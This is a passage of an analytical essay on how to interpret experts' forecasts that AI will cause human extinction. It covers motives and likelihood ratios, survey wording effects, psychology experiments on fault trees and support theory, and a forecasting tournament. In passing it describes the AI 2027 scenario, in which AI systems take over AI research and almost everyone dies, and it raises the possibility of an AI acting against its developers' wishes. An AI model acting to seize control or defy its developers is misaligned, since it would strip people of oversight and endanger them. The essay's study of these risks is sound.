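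Alexander cites a wider sample, a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The result is hard to explain by AI companies' need to sell shares, and it gives little support to either extreme.

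Alexander goes further and claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or never worked at one. His evidence is mostly a list of prominent names. To compare likelihoods, he would also need to count the people in each group who have stayed quiet.

### What a motive does to a forecast

A motive can't make a forecast false. Huang would profit if AI were safe, and Yudkowsky would sell more books if people feared it, but either could still be right. MIRI's essay would be just as strong or weak if Huang had written it, because readers can examine the argument for themselves.

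Motives matter more when readers can't check a claim for themselves. Employees of AI companies may describe unreleased models that outsiders can't test, or give an overall probability without being able to explain every step behind it. Even when each published argument is sound, a person may have left out arguments against their conclusion.

We can use a likelihood ratio to work out how much a motive should reduce our trust. An honest expert might call AI dangerous 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing this expert's warning would multiply the odds of danger by 4, raising a forecast of 10% to 31%.

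Now suppose that half the time, a motive makes the expert call AI dangerous whatever the evidence. The two probabilities become

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if AI is dangerous

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't

The warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises a forecast of 10% to 14%. If the motive always determined what the expert said, the multiplier would be 1, as it is for prophecies of doom, and the forecast would stay at 10%. A person who learns that a warning was entirely self-serving should return to their earlier forecast, not adopt the opposite one. The same reasoning applies to Huang's reassurance.

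The same calculation applies to statements against interest. Suppose the motive makes the expert call AI *safe* half the time, whatever the evidence. The expert will now call it dangerous 40% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't, so the ratio is again 4. A warning from someone with a reason to stay quiet therefore counts as much as one from an honest expert with no stake. It could count for somewhat more if people need unusually strong evidence before they will speak against their interest. But if experts were no better than chance at recognizing danger, even a warning against the expert's interest would have a ratio of 1.

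### People who left

Hinton gave up his job at Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Alexander quotes him as putting the chance that his invention would destroy humanity at "between 10% and 50%". These warnings went against his pride as well as his employer's interests, since he was describing his own life's work as a possible catastrophe. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that he has kept up the warnings, joining 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI.

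Hinton was 75 when he left Google, so he had much less of a career to lose than a younger researcher, and his warnings made him far better known to the public. His departure is still strong evidence that he was sincere and that Google's interests weren't controlling what he said, but it doesn't show that his estimate, which he himself calls a wild guess, is accurate.

Coxon gave up more, at least relative to his age. He was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, and his resignation could have made them more valuable if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies. But he also suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary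 ban on improving AI models, which would be unlikely to benefit an OpenAI shareholder.

Coxon had heard colleagues at both companies talk about AI, so he was in a good position to report what they believed. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon was a weaker witness on superintelligence, because nobody has experience of it. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would have to later.

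Coxon wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If they were exaggerating the danger to sell AI, they should sound more frightened in public than in private. Their private messages would be stronger evidence than one former employee's account, but the account is at least evidence against a deliberate marketing campaign.

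Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Soares, a former Google engineer whose forecast is even higher, has not added to his retirement savings for a decade. People who were only pretending to be afraid would be unlikely to make such sacrifices.

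But sacrificing something because of a forecast can give people a new motive to keep believing it. Someone who has given up a fortune or ten years of savings will find it painful to decide the forecast was wrong, and by then their friendships and reputation may depend on it too. So a sacrifice is good evidence of what someone believed when they made it, but weaker evidence that they have stayed open to changing their mind.

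### People who warn and keep building

paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Critics often treat this combination as proof that the warnings are insincere. Coxon explained it differently, writing that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves".

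That reasoning can be consistent. Suppose Amodei thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if Anthropic stops and 20% if it continues, because its rivals would otherwise build the same systems less carefully. Continuing would then reduce the risk, even though a 20% chance is horrifying. So he could choose to build without secretly thinking the risk is near zero. But that choice depends on believing that his own company makes the world safer, which money and pride would encourage him to believe. Jacobin makes this criticism when it says that the risk has become the justification for building.

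Amodei's forecast, which Scribner gives as 10% to 25%, also suits Anthropic's interests. At 99%, he would struggle to explain why Anthropic should build anything, and at 0% the company would have little reason to present itself as the careful alternative. Commercial interest therefore explains a middling forecast much better than a forecast of near-certain catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the industry, so critics who suspect their motives have to look to book sales, donors and identity instead. A near-zero forecast suits almost anyone who sells AI or the chips it runs on, which is a reason to give Huang's 0% little weight as testimony, but not to assume that the true figure is high.

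## The view that the numbers are too unstable to explain

Huang gave his 0% within days of dismissing other people's numbers. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that when the podcaster Ezra Klein put Hinton's forecast to him, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science". If that objection counts against 10%, it also counts against 0%. 0% is the bolder claim, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them, so no evidence could raise it. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that a few weeks earlier Huang had told AI companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control, so he evidently saw some danger, though not necessarily the end of the world.

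More consistent critics reject all the numbers. They think neither Yudkowsky nor LeCun has grounds for giving one, so we can learn little about the evidence from the gap between their forecasts.

### Grounds for a number

Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with weather forecasts, which rest on physics and long records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of safety data. Forecasts of extinction caused by AI have no similar basis. Shendruk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that the forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these figures, because a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine rather than a forecaster's hunch.

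Shendruk adds that averaging baseless numbers only gives another baseless number. That goes a little too far, since averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person. But it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, and people who learned about AI risk from the same few writers probably share some. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who run forecasting tournaments, called them "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because forecasters have to wait so long to learn whether they were right.

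Philosophers call the general version of this complaint the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and each class gives it a different probability. For example, counting technologies gives one starting forecast for AI, and counting extinct mammals gives another. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because if a probability is a model's prediction, different models will naturally give different probabilities. But nobody can check which models of extinction are well calibrated.

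Hinton seems to agree with the critics when he says, in a BBC interview quoted by Harford, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Yet he also called 10% "not unreasonable", and a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports him saying it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. These remarks are compatible, since you can be unsure whether a stranger is 40 or 50 and still know that they aren't 5. But Hinton is then claiming to know the number's rough range, which is what LeCun disputes.

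Harford's own complaint is more about usefulness. He retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A p(doom) is limited in the same way, because no one can learn from it what would go wrong or how to prevent it. Harford also warns that forecasts often serve purposes other than accuracy. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had a poor method but did well by advertising the predictions that came true.

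### How the question changes the answer

The most striking evidence of instability comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity in 2022. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for their estimates as percentages. It then gave people from the same sample a list of ten events with their probabilities, including the toss of a coin (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

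| How the institute asked | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| As a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| As "1 in X", with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The second AI forecast is 600,000 times smaller than the first. Even going from 99% to 1% divides the odds by only 9,801.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up that left out the rarest examples. Several people chose the lowest number still on the list. He thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low.

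People can also use a high number to say that a risk is low. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction. When asked whether she meant the risk was zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

The examples probably pulled some people's answers too low, so the second set of answers does not show that the percentages were a mistake. If the chance of extinction from all causes stayed at 1 in 15 million for every period of this length, humanity would last about a billion years on average, far longer than any species of mammal has lasted.

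Examples can help people estimate small probabilities, though. Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she said it was lower than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. But Karger could look up the answer for stings, which he can't do for an AI catastrophe.

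When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to thinking about probabilities than the public, and many of them already had views about AI, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public could turn a forecast of 3% into one of 0.005%.

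### What AI researchers were asked

Among AI researchers, the known effects of wording are much smaller. In 2023 Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 of them and gave different people different versions of the extinction question. One version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version counted the same outcome only if it happened because people were unable to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

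The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning loss of control may have helped people picture how the disaster would happen. Still, the mean rose by only a fifth, and much of the doubling of the median is due to people's preference for round numbers, which lets a median jump straight from 5% to 10%.

Even this small effect makes it hard to track opinion over time. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least 10%. Concern seems to have at least doubled compared with the 5% figure from 2023, but it may not have changed compared with that year's 10% figure.

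Kestin and Soares reused the first version in March 2026, when Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded" and offered seven ranges to choose from. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 audience members was 40–60%. The median was surely high mainly because people who go to a talk about such a book are already worried. But the added assumption probably raised the answers, and the list of ranges may have too, because 40–60% was the middle option and only one of the seven was below 5%. That lowest range would also have grouped a forecast of 4% with a forecast of one in a billion.

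### What a median hides

In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The highest superforecaster answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding six answers of exactly zero. Among superforecasters and experts combined, again excluding zeros, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

None of this is visible in the median. Half the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less, and the median would have been the same if that half had all said 0.3% or all said one in a trillion. Converted to a risk per year, the answers from the whole tournament have a median of 0.013% and a mean of 0.12%, about nine times as high, because a few very worried people pull the mean up. The median better describes a typical forecaster, but someone who thought each forecaster equally likely to be right should use the mean.

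Even the size of the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters depends on how we measure it. The experts' median forecast was 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030 but only 8 times for extinction by 2100, while the gap in percentage points grew from 0.02 to 2.6.

Much of the spread is among tiny numbers and probably isn't real disagreement. Going from one in a billion to one in a million takes as much evidence as going from one in a thousand to even odds, and almost nobody has reasons that precise. Karger says there is very little research on whether anyone can tell such small chances apart. Events this unlikely almost never happen, so a forecaster who said one in a million will look about as accurate as one who said one in a trillion. His colleagues have started testing people on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths by lightning. Early results from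 a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others.

### Deciding without a number

Even if governments reject every numerical estimate, they still have to decide whether to pay for safety research or restrict the most powerful systems. Karger argues that people who make such decisions rely on forecasts anyway, usually without stating them. He suggests checking whether a decision would change if the risk were 0.3% instead of 3%.

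Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government would pay for it if it cut the chance of extinction by at least 0.01 percentage points. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert would both support it, because it is worth adopting if the risk is at least 0.1%. A much more expensive measure that also removed a tenth of the risk might be worth adopting only if it cut the chance of extinction by at least one percentage point, which requires a risk of at least 10%. Yudkowsky would accept that measure, but the median superforecaster and the median AI expert would reject it.

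Someone who refuses to give a number but opposes the cheap measure is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, which in practice is close to treating it as zero, unless they doubt that the measure would work. They can avoid implying a number by supporting measures that are worth taking whatever the risk, such as better computer security, but a proposal to halt AI development can't be judged without estimating the risk.

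Hinton's answer to Huang also relies on a rough number. According to Constantin, he told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The argument works at 10% and probably at 1%, but not at one in a million, since people board buses every day knowing that a few crash.

Relative judgments may be steadier than absolute ones. When the institute changed its question to the public, the median forecasts for AI extinction and for all extinction both fell by a factor of more than half a million, but the AI median went only from 40% to 50% of the median for all extinction. This is only modest evidence, because people could produce the same pattern by giving a part a somewhat lower number than the whole. Rankings can also shift. The public's median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 2% for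 AI and 2% for nuclear war, but when Rethink Priorities asked a different sample in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

The tournament's forecasters were more consistent about priorities. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that both superforecasters and experts would make AI the first priority for extra resources. She also reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when they assumed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, would arrive by 2070. A forecaster can have little faith in the 0.38% estimate and still be fairly confident that early arrival would make extinction several times more likely.

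### Comparisons that hold up

Someone who forecasts one in a million and someone who forecasts one in a billion probably both mean "no", and we shouldn't look for a psychological explanation of the difference. Someone who says 5% may agree completely with someone who says 10%, if they answered different questions. The boundary between near-zero forecasts and forecasts of 2% or 3% is also blurry, since a new format moved the public's median far across it. Comparisons in this range are meaningful only when people have answered the same question in the same format, or when one person has answered it twice.

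The gap between near-zero and near-certain forecasts is harder to dismiss. Changing the question made low forecasts much lower and doubled a median of 5%, but it didn't turn "almost certainly not" into "almost certainly" in any of these surveys. People at the extremes also act in line with their forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the industry, while LeCun is raising money to build more capable AI. Even without the percentages, their writing would make it obvious that Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone and that LeCun doesn't. That disagreement needs an explanation, even if nobody can say whether LeCun's forecast is closer to 0.5% or to one in a million.

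## What experiments show about imagining failures and judging their probability

Limited imagination might explain part of the gap between LeCun's forecast and Yudkowsky's. Nobody can measure what either man has failed to imagine about superintelligence, but psychologists have studied for decades how people judge outcomes they haven't thought of or find hard to picture, mostly by asking about familiar things such as cars, illnesses and elections. Their results support two opposite predictions, that people will underestimate a risk when their list of ways it could happen is incomplete and overestimate it when they have a vivid or detailed story about it.

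### Causes missing from the list

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published the classic experiment in 1978 and describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

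The 93 students who saw the full tree assigned a combined 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have assigned 46.8% to "other", but the 29 who saw that tree assigned 14%.

| Who judged, and what their tree lacked | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the gap | "Other" as they judged it | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
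|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

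These figures divide failures among their causes, whereas a p(doom) is the chance that the failure happens at all. A second study by the same team came closer to testing judgments of that kind. People who saw a short tree judged a starting failure from any cause less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Critics who attribute AI forecasts to limited imagination assume that a short list has the same effect on those forecasts, whether it lists failure modes or safeguards.

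Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the neglect of the "other" category. The first is availability, the tendency to judge things by how easily they come to mind. A cause missing from the tree may not come to mind at all. The second is ambiguity, since a person who sees no ignition branch might file an ignition fault under "battery". The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes. That assumption would be sensible for a mechanic's list, but much less sensible for anyone's list of ways superintelligence could go wrong.

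### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around results like these. In *Support Theory* (1994) they proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for the judged probability that A is true and B is not, when exactly one of them must be:

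P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now suppose that a general description H covers two specific ones, H₁ and H₂, which don't overlap. The theory assumes that

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Naming the parts, which psychologists call unpacking, may therefore raise the support for H, and judging each part separately and adding up the results may raise it further. Suppose that, for one forecaster, "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI doesn't" has a support of 9, which makes the forecast 10%. If naming two failure modes doubles the support for catastrophe, the forecast rises to 2/11, or 18%. If naming several safeguards then doubles the support for "AI doesn't", the forecast falls back to 10%.

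In one of the experiments behind the theory, people estimated the chance that a death in the United States was due to cancer (18%), a heart attack (22%) or some other natural cause (33%), for a total of 73%. Another group estimated the chance of death from any natural cause at 58%. The true figure was above 90%, according to the death counts that Slovic and colleagues used, so the total of the separate estimates was more accurate than the single estimate.

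Doctors also give a set of possibilities more total probability when more of them are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50%. For the other half, the list also named appendicitis and two more illnesses. Those three and "none of the above" should have added up to the same 50%, but they added up to 69%. The first group put the probability of gastroenteritis at 31%, and the second put it at 16%.

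The longer list doesn't always give the better answer. Redelmeier and colleagues also described a man who had just had a heart attack to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv, and asked each doctor how likely one of four outcomes was, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. When medical students in Toronto judged only whether this patient would survive the hospital stay or die there, the two averages added up to 99%. So people overrate a specific possibility when the alternatives aren't named, rather than overrating whatever they are asked about.

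How far people's probabilities add up to more than 100% depends on the evidence they are given. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and asked them to judge the probability of each. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the student had taken statistics, which suits all four subjects, than when the student had taken physics, which suits none of them very well. Similarly, news that AI systems have become more capable makes nearly every failure mode easier to believe, so a forecaster who judges the failure modes one at a time can count the same news in favour of each.

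### How a list can mislead

According to support theory, the excess arises partly because a longer list reminds people of causes they had overlooked. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) instead attributes it to random errors in otherwise correct reasoning. An estimate of a 1% chance can be wrong by much more upwards than downwards, so adding up many such estimates also adds up many small exaggerations.

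*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* works with a related model. A person calls to mind *N* cases, counts how many of them include the event, and shades the answer towards 50% because the sample is small. If the true probability is P, the average judgment is

N / (N + 2α) × P + α / (N + 2α)

where α sets the amount of shading. Take *N* = 18 and α = 1, so that the judgment averages 0.9 × P + 0.05. Suppose there are five failure modes that don't overlap and each has a true probability of 1%. The forecaster will judge each of them to be 5.9% likely, for a total of 29.5%. Asked about the whole risk in one question, the same forecaster will say 9.5%. The correct answer is 5%. With these invented numbers, splitting the question has tripled the forecast without reminding the forecaster of anything.

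Both accounts predict that longer lists produce higher totals, so the experiments on doctors can't easily distinguish between them. If the main problem is forgotten causes, a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe near zero should write a longer list and trust the higher total, but if the main problem is noise, the higher total is mostly error.

Listing specific causes can also lower a forecast. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people thought death from disease less likely when the question listed pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) counts this effect as evidence against support theory. Pneumonia is a weak example of a fatal disease. A sceptic who hears a similarly weak example of AI catastrophe, such as AI killing everyone by harvesting people as raw material, could also end up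 less worried.

*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports a repeat of an experiment in which people saw either a single probability for an outcome or several small probabilities that added up to the same total. Those who saw the small probabilities judged the outcome less likely. The effect was strong among people who didn't mention the total when they explained their answers, and absent among those who did. People who see six failure modes listed at 3% each may likewise judge failure less likely than if they saw the total, which is 18% if the failure modes don't overlap.

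### Picturing an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups didn't differ in the win-loss record they predicted. Asking students to explain the outcome as well made no difference in either experiment, so imagining it seems to have been enough to change their expectations.

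In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a reprint of a 1985 paper, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) found that when a disease was hard to picture, trying to imagine it could make people think they were less likely to catch it. This closely fits the complaint about sceptics. When someone like Andrew Ng can't see how AI would cause extinction, the feeling of difficulty could lower their forecast by more than their failure to think of a way justifies.

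The difficulty of recalling examples can influence people's judgments more than the number they recall. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled 12 rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the last few were hard to recall. Similarly, people who try to recall many of their own risky behaviours judge their risk to be lower than do people who recall only a few. A sceptic asked for twenty ways AI could kill everyone might feel reassured if they could think of only seven.

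Newer experiments give some reason to doubt the basic effect. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, assigned 277 people in Norway to one of four groups. One group imagined sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire, another imagined that this might have happened on a past trip, a third thought about terrorism in general terms, and the fourth did none of these. All four rated the risk of terror attacks about the same. Terrorism may already have been so vivid that imagining it added nothing, so Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, tested floods and extreme temperatures. They again found no effect, whether the event was easy or hard to picture. They had registered the plans for both studies in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable analysis afterwards.

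These studies measured perceived risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, so they do not exactly repeat Carroll's experiments. In a pilot survey of tourists, people who found the effects of climate change easier to imagine also judged them more probable, with a correlation of 0.44. But people may find it easier to imagine what they already expect. The claim that picturing a catastrophe makes it seem more likely therefore has weaker support than the claim about omitted causes.

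Imagining an event may raise its judged probability more in some tasks than in others. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. Publicity may also affect people's judgments. Slovic and colleagues describe how scientists who first raised the remote dangers of genetic engineering came to regret it, because the scariest scenarios got the widest coverage. Two newspapers they studied ran about three times as many articles on murder as on disease, though disease killed almost a hundred times as many people. Readers' errors about the frequency of causes of death closely followed the coverage, but editors may also print what readers already fear.

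### Detailed stories

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to be true, but often makes it feel more probable. In 1983 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that many people who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same error about world affairs. One group gave a higher probability to the Soviet Union invading Poland and the United States then breaking off diplomatic relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason.

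The invasion supplied a cause for the break in relations, which is hard to picture without one. But people misjudge the probability of combined events even without a story. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people sets of three spinners, like those in a board game, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. Fewer than half consistently kept their answers within the maximum possible, which is the chance for the least likely spinner. Participants as a group greatly overestimated the combined chance. Fischhoff cites an earlier study in which people much preferred a gamble on four fairly likely events all happening to one on a single unlikely event with the same overall chance. This is like preferring a bet on four heads in a row to a 1 in 16 lottery.

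This matters for scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research, and in one of its two endings almost everyone dies. If a story like this has twenty independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 12%. A reader who finds the whole sequence convincing has probably made the same mistake as the forecasters who read about Poland.

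Readers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that an ending is improbable because one story leading to it is. Events could reach the same ending by many other routes. Someone could reasonably raise their forecast after reading *AI 2027*, even if every date in it is wrong, if it introduced them to the possibility that AI might automate AI research. They would have less reason to do so if they had already considered that possibility for years.

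In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had political experts work through various ways that events in a country might unfold. The probabilities they then gave to competing outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities most. Their openness to unfamiliar scenarios apparently also led them to take too many seriously at once.

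When a person thinks about only one side of the question, the two kinds of error, leaving possibilities out and overweighting vivid ones, push the forecast in the same direction. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero may list few failure modes and clearly picture engineers fixing each one, as they fixed the turbojet. Someone who puts it near certainty may vividly picture defeat and list few safeguards.

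### Remedies

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend naming the alternatives in as much detail as the possibility under discussion. In their Stanford experiment, naming three more illnesses halved the probability assigned to gastroenteritis. The experiment doesn't show that the lower figure was more accurate, because the patient was invented and had no true diagnosis. For AI, the recommendation would mean that anyone who names five failure modes should also name specific ways people might prevent or survive them. Schwarz's results suggest asking for only a few routes to each outcome.

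Another precaution is to add up the numbers before reacting to them. People who mentioned the total did not show the unlikelihood effect, but they had noticed the total themselves and might have been better at the task anyway, so telling everyone the total may not help as much.

Imagination can also improve a forecast if it comes with facts. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes studies from 2021 in which psychologists paired information about the risk of catching COVID-19 with an exercise in imagining the consequences. This made people's sense of the risk more accurate, but the method requires that someone already know the risk.

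Teaching people about probability has helped only a little. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. Those who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, and those who gave a million to one or more were right 90% of the time. Another group first had a 20-minute lecture on odds and how to match them to the facts, but was still wrong on about one in six of the answers given odds of 50 to 1 or higher. Seven well-known engineers were also overconfident when they predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven missed. If each range had really had an independent 50% chance, all seven would miss once in 128 attempts on average.

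### From car engines to superintelligence

The best-supported of these findings is that people overestimate the probability of possibilities a list names and underestimate the probability of those it leaves out. The car experiment found this effect in students and mechanics, and unpacking experiments found it in doctors in two countries. *Medicine in words and numbers* found it in three more medical cases, whether people answered in words or in numbers. Sloman's pneumonia result is an exception.

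All of these people spent a few minutes on somebody else's question. Yudkowsky and LeCun have had decades to extend their lists, which should reduce the effect of simple forgetting. However, drivers know a lot about why cars don't start, while nobody has seen a superintelligence fail, so forecasters have to rely on imagination much more than the mechanics did and could omit much more. They could also have grown used to their favourite stories, and Bø and Wolff cite evidence that repeatedly imagining an event makes it seem more likely.

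The laboratory effects are modest, which is a reason not to attribute too much to them. Unpacking raised the probability doctors gave to "none of the above" from 50% to 69%, which roughly doubles the odds. The effect was about the same for death from natural causes. Moving a forecast from 1% to 99% would take more than thirteen such doublings. The effect of omission is also limited. A person who thinks of only half the real risk will say 2% when they should say 4%. To say 0.01%, they would have to miss all but one part in 400 of the risk. That could happen to someone who had never considered that an AI system might act against its developers' wishes, but is unlikely for someone who has spent years arguing about it.

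## Whether argument and new scenarios change people's forecasts

If sceptics put the chance of AI catastrophe near zero because they haven't thought of how it could happen, describing possible scenarios to them should raise their forecasts. Arguing with well-informed sceptics should likewise lower worried people's forecasts if they have overlooked safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute has organized two long debates that come close to testing this, and other researchers have measured how forecasts change after a few minutes' reading or an evening lecture.

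### Four months of discussion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Later the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could argue again and revise their forecasts.

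The institute couldn't reward people for correctly predicting extinction, so it paid for accurate forecasts of nearer events, good guesses about what other participants would say, and the comments that teammates voted most useful. Participants could earn money by understanding and persuading one another, but not simply by agreeing.

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The AI experts' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

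The superforecasters' median fell after they heard from the experts, whereas it should have risen if they had been unaware of the dangers. The experts' median fell further, which would make sense if they had been overlooking safeguards. But Karger said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that news of growing attention to AI safety might also have reassured them. He put little weight on the change and called persuasion "largely a wash". Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other.

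Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalled that an expert relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and they got no further. On other questions, participants changed their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

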